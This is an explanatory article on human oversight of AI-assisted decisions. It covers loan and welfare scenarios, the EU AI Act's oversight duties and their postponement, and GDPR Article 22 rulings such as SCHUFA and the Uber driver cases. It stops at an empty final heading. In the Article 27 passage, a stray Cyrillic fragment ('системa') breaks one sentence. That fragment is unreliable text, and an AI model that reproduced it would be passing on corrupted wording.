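# Human oversight requirements for AI decisions across sectors and jurisdictions

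## What it means to require human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements that let people understand, supervise, correct or stop an AI system. Lawmakers and regulators in many countries now require some form of it where software helps decide who gets a loan, a job, a medical treatment or a welfare payment, and governments are debating it for weapons. The rules use similar terms but differ a good deal in what they require people to do.

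### One loan refusal, three arrangements

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan, and an AI system rates her risk of default above the bank's limit. Assessing credit risk is an ordinary use of AI. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators, and found that 54% of the firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling.

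In one version of this bank, a loan officer must approve each refusal before the letter goes out. He is then a human in the loop, a person who must act before each decision takes effect. In a second version, the system sends each letter by itself unless the officer, who follows the results on a screen, blocks or changes it. He is then a human on the loop (some regulators say "over the loop"), a person who monitors the system and can intervene but doesn't have to approve each decision.

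In a third version, nobody at the bank reviews the case unless the applicant appeals, and by then the refusal has taken effect. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, points out that people in her position may not know that AI influenced the outcome, and that a general explanation of how a system works gives them little basis for contesting the decision in their own case.

Having a person approve every case seems the safest of these arrangements, but it also takes the most work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which people with a background in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often went through the answers one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers chose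 the time limit, so the exercise cannot show how long a proper check takes. But a bank that buys a system to save labour also has to divide limited staff time among its cases.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that having a human in the loop differs in kind from having one on the loop. Their test is what would happen without the human. In the loop, the person controls a "gate", and no decision comes out unless someone opens it. On the loop, decisions come out by default and the person holds a "switch". An officer who signs 300 refusals a day without reading them is still in the loop because every letter waits for his signature, whereas an officer with ten minutes to veto each letter is on the loop, however carefully he reads. A well-known scale of automation from 2000 places approval and timed veto on neighbouring steps, which implies that the second is only slightly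 more automated than the first.

It also matters whether a person reviews a decision before or after it takes effect, and the number of hours elapsed is a poor guide to this. If the letters are held overnight while the officer reviews the batch, he can still stop any of them. If they go out immediately and he reads the log on Friday, he can only change how the system treats later applicants. Baum and Laux's scheme also includes limits that people set in advance and revise based on results, such as a rule that the system may never refuse an existing customer. Appeals don't fit neatly into this scheme because they come after the decision takes effect, like the Friday review, but can still reverse the decision in the applicant's own case.

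A bank can combine several forms of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, where someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone looks for patterns across many cases and has the system retrained or redesigned. It adds a compliance layer, where someone enforces legal and contractual duties. A loan officer who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice that the system refuses applicants from one neighbourhood twice as often as those from another.

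### Being present and being able to supervise

Some legal duties concern whether a human took part in a decision, and others concern whether people can supervise the system. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions, which are those made without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to effectively supervise high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest duties short of a ban.

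Baum and Laux think the second sort of duty is more demanding. They argue that a person can satisfy the wording of Article 22 by rubber-stamping, that is, clicking "approve" on a system's output without judging the case. Article 14 requires the overseer to be prepared and actually able to intervene. They conclude that well-run monitoring may protect people better than a formal signature on every file.

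That contrast holds better for the text of the two laws than for how they are applied. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes 2018 EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If staff routinely apply automatic profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar position in September 2026. Crick reports that the committee wanted reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach their own view. He adds that they also need permission and practical power to act on it in the time they have.

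Baum and Laux reserve the phrase "human oversight" for people who stand outside the decision and can correct it. Regulators often use it more loosely. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission treats a doctor who makes the final diagnosis with AI advice as an example of active oversight. The wider usage suits a comparison of laws because legislators and employers rarely separate making a decision from overseeing it. A loan officer who must sign each refusal, for example, is often also responsible for noticing when the system goes wrong. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, but warn that someone who works inside a process loses critical distance from it. They propose adding a second overseer elsewhere in the organisation and using software that shows where the person's judgement departs from independent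 benchmarks.

An outside observer can't easily distinguish rubber-stamping from honest agreement. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites this figure in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) without concluding what it means. The officers may have had a good tool, or they may have shown automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell. Testing whether staff catch planted errors gives better evidence, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends doing so, along with periodic tests of how staff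 decide without the system's help.

A more basic doubt is whether adding a person improves decisions at all. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which humans and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination lost accuracy where the AI outperformed the humans and gained accuracy where it did not. So a human check may add less when the system is better, or even do harm. Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person, since an applicant may also want someone who can hear her explanation and answer for the result. Still, a legislator who requires oversight to reduce errors needs some account of when it does so.

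### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight, and argue that an overseer must meet four conditions to be effective, and that meeting all four is enough. The conditions are causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The EDPS gives real examples of each condition failing.

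Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. Overseers lack it if the stop button does not work or the organisation ignores their objections by default. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers were officially allowed to override the sorting, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

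Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to see the risk and what would reduce it. Police in the Basque Country began using a scale in 2010 to predict severe violence between partners, and judges later received its scores too. Police and judges reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the scores, did not know how much weight to give them, and in some instances followed them uncritically.

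Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying awake and attentive. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American accident investigators faulted the driver, but they also faulted Uber's system for doing too little to keep her attention on the road. Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, oversight is ineffective when the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, no matter who does it.

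An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce risk while giving due weight to the interests of others. Malice is the obvious reason an overseer might lack them, but targets are a more common one. According to the EDPS, performance targets in Robodebt, the Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy. Sterz and colleagues describe a milder conflict, in which a recruiter must guard against unfair rejections but also invite only the best candidates, and so has a reason to let a doubtful rejection stand.

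Real failures usually involve more than one of the four conditions. The Polish advisers, for example, also had too much work and too little training. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much is enough in a given setting, which is what a regulator or judge would most want to know. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding what a particular arrangement lacks than for deciding whether it is adequate. Some items on the EDPS checklist address such gaps, including written authority to override, power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and a maximum workload for each shift. But according to the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a design fault and should stay out of use until it is fixed.

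### Risk tolerance, accountability and two kinds of error

How much human oversight an institution provides depends partly on its risk tolerance, meaning how much chance of harm it accepts in return for a benefit. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the American standards agency NIST, defines risk by combining the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. It is part of a framework that NIST is now revising. NIST does not prescribe an acceptable level of risk, which depends on laws, industry norms and an organisation's own priorities and resources, and which it expects to change over time. The PDPC uses a grid of the same two quantities to choose how closely people should be involved. It accepts a system with no human oversight of individual decisions for an online shop's food recommendations, where a mistake does little harm. It also tells companies to consider whether a harm is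 reversible, whether a human check is feasible (in high-speed trading it is not), and how social norms differ between countries.

This kind of grid leaves out who bears the harm. When the bank wrongly approves a loan, it loses money and finds out when the borrower stops paying. When it wrongly refuses one, the applicant bears the loss, and the bank may never learn of its mistake because she has no chance to show that she would have repaid. A bank that follows only its own risk tolerance will therefore assign its reviewers to check approvals.

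Wrong refusals and wrong approvals call for different checks. Wrong refusals call for reasons, a route of appeal and review of adverse decisions, meaning those that refuse, end or reduce something a person wants or has. These checks don't catch wrong approvals, since people don't appeal against loans they have received. Requiring a second signature on large loans would catch some wrong approvals. Sampling can catch both kinds of error if the sample includes both refusals and approvals, as the EDPS checklist recommends, but it does little for people whose cases aren't sampled. If the bank wrongly refuses 100 applicants in a month, a reviewer who examines a random tenth of the refusals and spots every error will find about ten of the wrong ones, after the letters have gone out.

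Whether a false alarm or a missed case is worse depends on the setting. The EDPS contrasts a fraud alarm that blocks a legitimate payment, which annoys a customer, with a scan that misses a breast cancer, which can kill. Even users of the same product disagree. The PDPC describes how Suade Labs's software for regulatory reporting leaned towards false alarms until user research showed that some customers preferred the opposite error. The company now makes sure a person can adjust the software. A call for more oversight is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which mistakes the overseer should look for.

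Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. In finance, there is little agreement on who that should be. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors. Firms and vendors most often preferred to assign responsibility case by case.

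The loan officer should not be held responsible for a decision if he had no real say in it. Gaube and colleagues warn against arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Sterz and colleagues hold that power, knowledge and self-control together make someone morally responsible, so an overseer who lacks any of them is the wrong person to blame. People in that position seem to sense this themselves. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. Holding overseers to account can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues suggest that staff who must file a report after every override may stop overriding.

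### Four questions for comparing the rules

A rule may require human oversight because of the type of system, the lack of human involvement, the severity of the possible harm or the fact that a decision is adverse. If a rule protects people only against solely automated decisions, organisations have an incentive to claim that a human took part. Wilson and colleagues call vague claims of this kind "humanwashing".

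Oversight rules differ in what they require the overseer to do, which may be to sign each refusal, watch the system or hear appeals. A rule may also specify the information, time, expertise and authority the overseer must have, or it may leave these to the employer.

Responsibility for errors could fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, the deployer, which uses it in its own work (the bank, in the loan case), or the individual reviewer. If a rule doesn't name anyone, the applicant usually bears the loss.

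A regulator may enforce the duty by inspecting and fining before anyone complains, or a court may enforce it only once an injured person sues. In either case, someone has to be able to tell whether reviewers exercised judgement or merely signed off, which takes records of what they saw, how long they spent and when they disagreed. Some guidance is not enforced. For example, the EDPS offers its checklist to EU institutions for self-assessment and states that it is not a formal test of compliance.

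## The European Union's oversight duty for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems used in certain fields. It follows the pattern of EU product law. A company must make sure a system meets set requirements before selling it, and the organisation that uses the system has its own duties. The oversight duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 EU legislators postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

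Suppose a software company sells a city a tool that scores and ranks housing benefit applicants by how likely they are to qualify. The city's welfare officers consult the ranking when they decide whom to accept. The company is the provider and the city is the deployer.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much as NIST does, but a provider checks its product's intended purpose against two lists instead of estimating the risk itself. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only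 specific uses within each area are high-risk. They include judging who is eligible for essential public benefits, which covers the housing tool, and scoring a person's credit. A tool that assesses only companies is not on the list.

When the Commission considers adding uses to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, it must consider how dependent and vulnerable the affected people are, how easily someone can reverse the outcome, and whether a person can override the system (amended Act, reproduced in full in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider can't use the override criterion to take its own product off the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status. Because adding a human reviewer doesn't change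 that status, the Act gives providers little reason to add one just for appearance.

There is an exemption, in Article 6(3), for listed systems that don't materially influence decisions. The provider must show that its system does no more than one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
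- prepare for an assessment that comes later

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Software could qualify if it only turned housing applications into searchable text and filed them in fixed folders, or found the relevant legal provisions for an officer. It could not qualify if it scored or ranked the applications, labelled documents as more or less useful, or recommended a result in a particular case. A tool that scores or ranks housing applicants would also be excluded because the exemption never covers profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's circumstances or behaviour. Splitting the tool into modules that each look harmless wouldn't exempt it, since the Commission assesses their combined effect.

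Providers judge their own eligibility for the exemption, which is its weak point. A provider that claims it must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the assessment, but nobody has to approve it first. Providers also lack settled guidance, and even the Commission's final version will not bind the courts. The Commission published its draft in May 2026, after a legal deadline of 2 February, and has no formal timetable for adopting it, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

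A deployer can also become a provider. If the welfare office started ranking applicants with a general-purpose chatbot that was not high-risk, it would change the chatbot's intended purpose and take on the provider's duties. The chatbot's maker might also have those duties. In the European Commission's view, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not exempt a maker whose marketing promotes such uses.

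### What the provider must build

The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, begins by requiring the provider to build a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. For the housing tool, this might mean a screen that shows what lowered an applicant's score and lets the officer correct it.

Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as officers treating a low rank as a refusal. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Article 9, on risk management, likewise requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to control those that remain. A provider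 therefore can't sell a carelessly designed scoring model and rely on welfare officers to correct it.

Under the third paragraph, oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the provider might build the housing tool so that the officer cannot close a file without entering a reason. It might also instruct the city to have a second officer check a sample of low-ranked applications each week. Either way, the provider decides on the measures before the sale, when it may know little about how busy a particular welfare office is.

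The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop

This list overlaps with the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. It covers power and knowledge well but attention less well, since overseers who know about automation bias may still fail to resist it. It omits motives, so a city could give its officers every ability on the list and still reward them for closing files quickly.

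None of these four paragraphs requires a person to approve each decision. An officer who monitors the system and can intervene could satisfy them, although Article 22 of the GDPR separately restricts solely automated decisions.

The fifth paragraph is stricter and applies only to remote biometric identification, which typically means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

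Even then, police may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output. To search recorded footage for a particular suspect, they must normally request authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours.

### What the deployer must do

The city's duties come mainly from Article 26. The city must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An officer whose manager forbids overrides, as some managers did in Poland's public employment service, would plainly lack authority. It is less clear whether officers must have enough time. Unlike the EDPS checklist, the article doesn't call for a maximum workload, and it leaves the city free to organise its own staff. Someone could argue that "support" includes enough time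 to read each file, but a regulator or court would have to accept this.

The city must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when officers follow the instructions, it must suspend the tool and tell the provider and the authorities. It must immediately report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Banks satisfy the general monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

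Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs could show that an officer accepted a score, but Article 26 doesn't require a record of the officer's reasons or how long the officer took, so the logs may not reveal rubber-stamping.

As a public authority, the city may not use the tool if it finds that the tool is missing from the EU database. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. Deployers may not realise how many of these duties are theirs. An adviser writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeatedly found that organisations regarded their Article 26 duties as "the vendor's job".

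Before first using the tool, the city must assess its likely impact on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they risk and how human oversight will work. Article 27 of the Act imposes this duty on public bodies, deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, and private companies that provide public services. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of such services.

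If the software company sold a similar tool to a private employer for ranking job applicants, the employer would have most of the same duties but would not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. This duty depends on who deploys the системa tool, even though a wrongly rejected job applicant may lose as much as a wrongly refused tenant. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum, so member states may demand stricter scrutiny before a public body deploys a system. It contrasts this with the provider's duties, which the Act harmonises fully so that companies can sell the same product across the EU.

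### Who enforces the duties

National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce most of the high-risk rules. The main exception is for systems built on a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, by the same company or corporate group that developed the model. The Commission's AI Office generally has sole responsibility for supervising these systems, except in some sectors that have their own supervisors.

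If the housing tool's maker licenses a model from another company, both the maker and the city answer to national authorities. If a large AI developer built the tool on its own model, the developer would normally answer to the AI Office, and the city to a national authority. A complaint about poor oversight could then involve both regulators, with the AI Office examining the interface and the national authority examining the staffing. National authorities can ask the AI Office to act, and it has up to four months to say whether it will.

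Agent Liability EU (2026) notes in a guide for companies that deployers who breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine does not compensate an applicant who lost her home because of a bad score. The EU had planned a directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025, and Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that nothing has replaced it. The remaining EU-level measure is a revised product liability directive, which makes defects easier to prove. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026.

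### The postponement and the missing standards

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the main reasons were that technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late. Legislators concluded that keeping the original schedule would raise costs too much.

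The Commission first proposed a movable start date for the Annex III duties. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, they would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. The final law kept only the latest possible dates. Companies can now plan around a known deadline, but the duties will start then even if the standards are not ready.

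Banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, 2026), but in November civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). According to the preamble, the changes aim to simplify compliance without reducing protection. That is hard to accept for the months of the delay, because someone whom the housing tool wrongly ranks low in early 2027 will still have her rights under data protection law but can't rely on Article 14 or Article 26.

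Some high-risk systems will have much longer to comply, because the Act exempts those already on the market before a cut-off date until their design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit by then can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, so the city has a final deadline, but a private employer with an old, unchanged ranking tool does not. The exemption gives providers a reason to sell early and then avoid significant redesigns, even ones that would make oversight easier.

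The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Since February 2025, organisations had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they need only take measures to support its development. Legislators cited the burden on smaller companies. Article 26 will still require trained overseers when it takes effect, but until then employers are under less pressure to train them.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.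 Providers therefore have no recognised technical standard for effective oversight. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued a guideline on Article 14, but the Commission has yet to issue its guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements.

The people who write the oversight standard will in practice decide much of what "effective" means, so a complaint about how they work carries some weight. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

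### Can anyone test whether oversight is effective?

Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, partly to confirm that they meet the Act's technical requirements. Article 14 is one of those requirements, so a provider must in some sense test whether people can oversee its system, though the Act doesn't specify how. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the housing tool has an override button and that the officers attended a course, but not that they would notice a wrong score.

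While the Act was still a proposal, a researcher writing in The Parliament Magazine argued that it should require randomised controlled trials of human oversight as part of the assessment before sale. In the researcher's own experiment, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked and several rounds of practice. The researcher accepted that oversight sometimes succeeds, as when British child welfare experts corrected bad algorithmic advice, but argued that legislators couldn't assume it would. If a trial showed that human oversight could not prevent a system's biases, the provider would have to keep the system off the market in its current form.

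A trial of the housing tool might give the same set of past applications to two randomly chosen groups of officers, one with the tool's scores and one without. The researchers would deliberately make some scores wrong, then count how often officers corrected bad scores and how often they overrode good ones. Both counts matter because an officer who rejected every score would catch all the errors but make many new ones. Such trials are feasible, since the Commission's own experiment on oversight involved 1,411 recruiters and bankers.

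The final Act doesn't require trials, and cost isn't the only reason to be cautious about them. A provider can test its interface on officers it recruits, but it can't reproduce the workload, targets and managers of every city that buys the tool. People may also be more alert when they know they're being tested. A trial before sale could therefore show whether effective oversight is possible with a given design. To find out whether a particular city achieves it, someone would have to test the city's own staff at work, for example by planting errors, as the EDPS recommends.

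Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, doubts that regulators can verify whether staff are able to oversee an AI system, because that ability doesn't show in the system's output and fades when the system is good and staff rarely need to step in. Regulators can see procedures, such as training and job assignments, but these are a poor guide to the ability itself. Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians read knee scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

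Bauer proposes instead that a firm selling AI-assisted expert work contractually pledge to pay its client a large sum if the work fails, which only a firm with capable human reviewers could afford to do. The "penalties" in the model are these payments, not fines under the AI Act. Let *v* be the value of the work to the client, *θ* the probability that the client can prove a failure, and *m* the largest multiple of the loss that a court will enforce. Because some failures go unproved, the pledge must be at least *v/θ* to compensate the client fully. A court will enforce at most *mv*, so the pledge can work only if *m* is at least 1/*θ* and the firm has enough money to pay. For work worth €100,000 with a 50% chance of proving a failure, the firm must pledge €200,000, and courts must be willing to enforce double the loss.

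In English law, courts can enforce a clause for more than the actual loss if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to that interest. Bauer asks what would happen if courts recognised the upkeep of human expertise as such an interest. Clients would pay for that expertise only if they expected courts to enforce large pledges, and courts would see an interest worth protecting only if clients were already paying for it. Two outcomes can therefore sustain themselves: either courts award only the actual loss and nobody buys proven oversight, or they enforce larger pledges and a market for it develops. Bauer puts the tipping point between them in England at about 1.77 times the loss. If insurers withdrew cover for long enough, the market could fall below that point and stay there even after cover returned.

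A proof checker has confirmed the model's core logic, but the legal numbers are calibrations, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. The scheme would also do little for benefit applicants, who have no contract with the software company and can't bargain for a pledge.

The two proposals differ on whether a regulator can measure overseers' ability. Bauer assumes that a regulator can verify it no better than a client can, but trials and planted errors measure it directly, at least for the cases tested. Bauer's point about fading skills is a good reason to repeat those tests, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Deciding what counts as a pass is a harder problem for a regulator. If the city's officers catch seven of ten planted errors, Article 14 gives no way to tell whether their oversight is effective.

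## Credit scores and driver dismissals before European courts

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018, whereas the AI Act's oversight duties have been postponed. Courts and regulators have used Article 22 against companies that said people, not software, had made the decision.

### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Despite the word "right", the article works as a ban. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that a company can breach it even if nobody has invoked it.

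The ban on solely automated decisions does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards, and the CJEU held that these include the same rights.

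Human involvement can therefore matter both before and after a decision. The ban doesn't apply if someone has real influence before the decision is made. Otherwise, the company needs an exception and usually has to make a person available afterwards. For example, a bank needs an exception if it reviews refusals only on appeal, but not if a loan officer properly examines each one before it is issued.

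### When a credit score is itself the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict whether someone will repay a loan. A lender refused a woman, whom the court calls OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

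The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU checked three conditions. For the first, it read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, which met the second condition without any inquiry into what bank staff did. The third condition, a significant effect on the person, depended on how lenders used the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loan applicants whose scores were too low "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself an automated decision.

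The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain how it had calculated the score, and the bank, which might have that duty, would generally lack the information to do so.

The SCHUFA ruling weakens the defence that a human made the decision. Suppose a loan officer signs every refusal and nearly always follows the credit score. To show that his involvement is fabricated, an applicant would need evidence of how he works. After SCHUFA, she can challenge the credit agency instead and point to what lenders do with low scores, regardless of whether loan officers rubber-stamp the scores or agree with them.

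However, Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the score counted as a decision because of the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about refusals. The CJEU set no threshold, so it is unclear whether a score would still count if banks refused only 70% of people with low scores. An agency's legal position also depends on how its clients behave, which it may not be able to observe.

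The judgment allowed SCHUFA to continue credit scoring if an exception applied. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that German law provided a valid one because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left that question to them. Even with an exception, the person who intervenes might work for the agency rather than the bank, and could then correct a wrong entry but not grant the loan.

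### What a company has to explain

An applicant who doesn't know why she was turned down will struggle to contest the decision. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a dispute over this problem. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her too great a risk. Yet the information the agency later gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did little to explain the refusal.

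In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not given CK a sufficient explanation. The ruling became final, but the city authority in Vienna declined to enforce it. The authority thought the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided nothing more since the ruling. CK went to court again. A court-appointed expert thought that CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

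In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that someone in CK's position can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. An agency might say that a customer would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

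An explanation like this is easier to use than a formula, but the customer can't readily tell whether it is true, and CK had good reason to be suspicious. The ruling partly addresses this problem by requiring a company that claims the details are secret to show them to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU held that an Austrian rule generally denying access when it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

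The right to this explanation applies to automated decisions under Article 22. A company that can show a person made the decision therefore avoids both the ban and the duty to explain.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber used software to detect possible fraud by its drivers. Four drivers whose accounts it had deactivated took it to court. According to WageIndicator's March 2021 case summary, Uber said that it deactivated a driver only after two employees of its risk team had agreed to do so. On appeal, it maintained that members of the team, based in Kraków, had investigated each case manually.

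In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its human review of driver dismissals was much more than "a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the case, nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The entry adds that Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. TaxiPoint, a trade publication, reports that Uber had also failed to make the reviewers' qualifications clear.

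The court in effect asked for evidence that a review could change the outcome. A second reviewer adds little if both employees look at the same fraud alert and neither knows the driver's explanation. Figures on how many flagged drivers the team had cleared might have helped Uber, even if it hadn't spoken to every driver. It also mattered that Uber had to supply the proof, because a driver in London or Lisbon can't find out how long an employee in Kraków spent on his file.

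Uber replied that people had reviewed the cases and that the lower court had accepted this, according to TaxiPoint. The disagreement between the two courts shows how much depends on the proof a judge demands. The same review may count as meaningful human involvement to a judge who accepts a description of the procedure, but not to one who asks for results.

The same court ruled on the ride-hailing company Ola the same day. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on Ola, drivers wanted to see their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and information on how the company allocated journeys. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (a misleading title, since the rulings concerned data rights) describes how these scores and profiles fed into automated decisions about work and pay. As with SCHUFA's scores, they could affect someone's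 income well before anybody formally dismissed him. The court rejected the companies' argument that disclosure would undermine security and expose trade secrets.

### What lawsuits won, and what they missed

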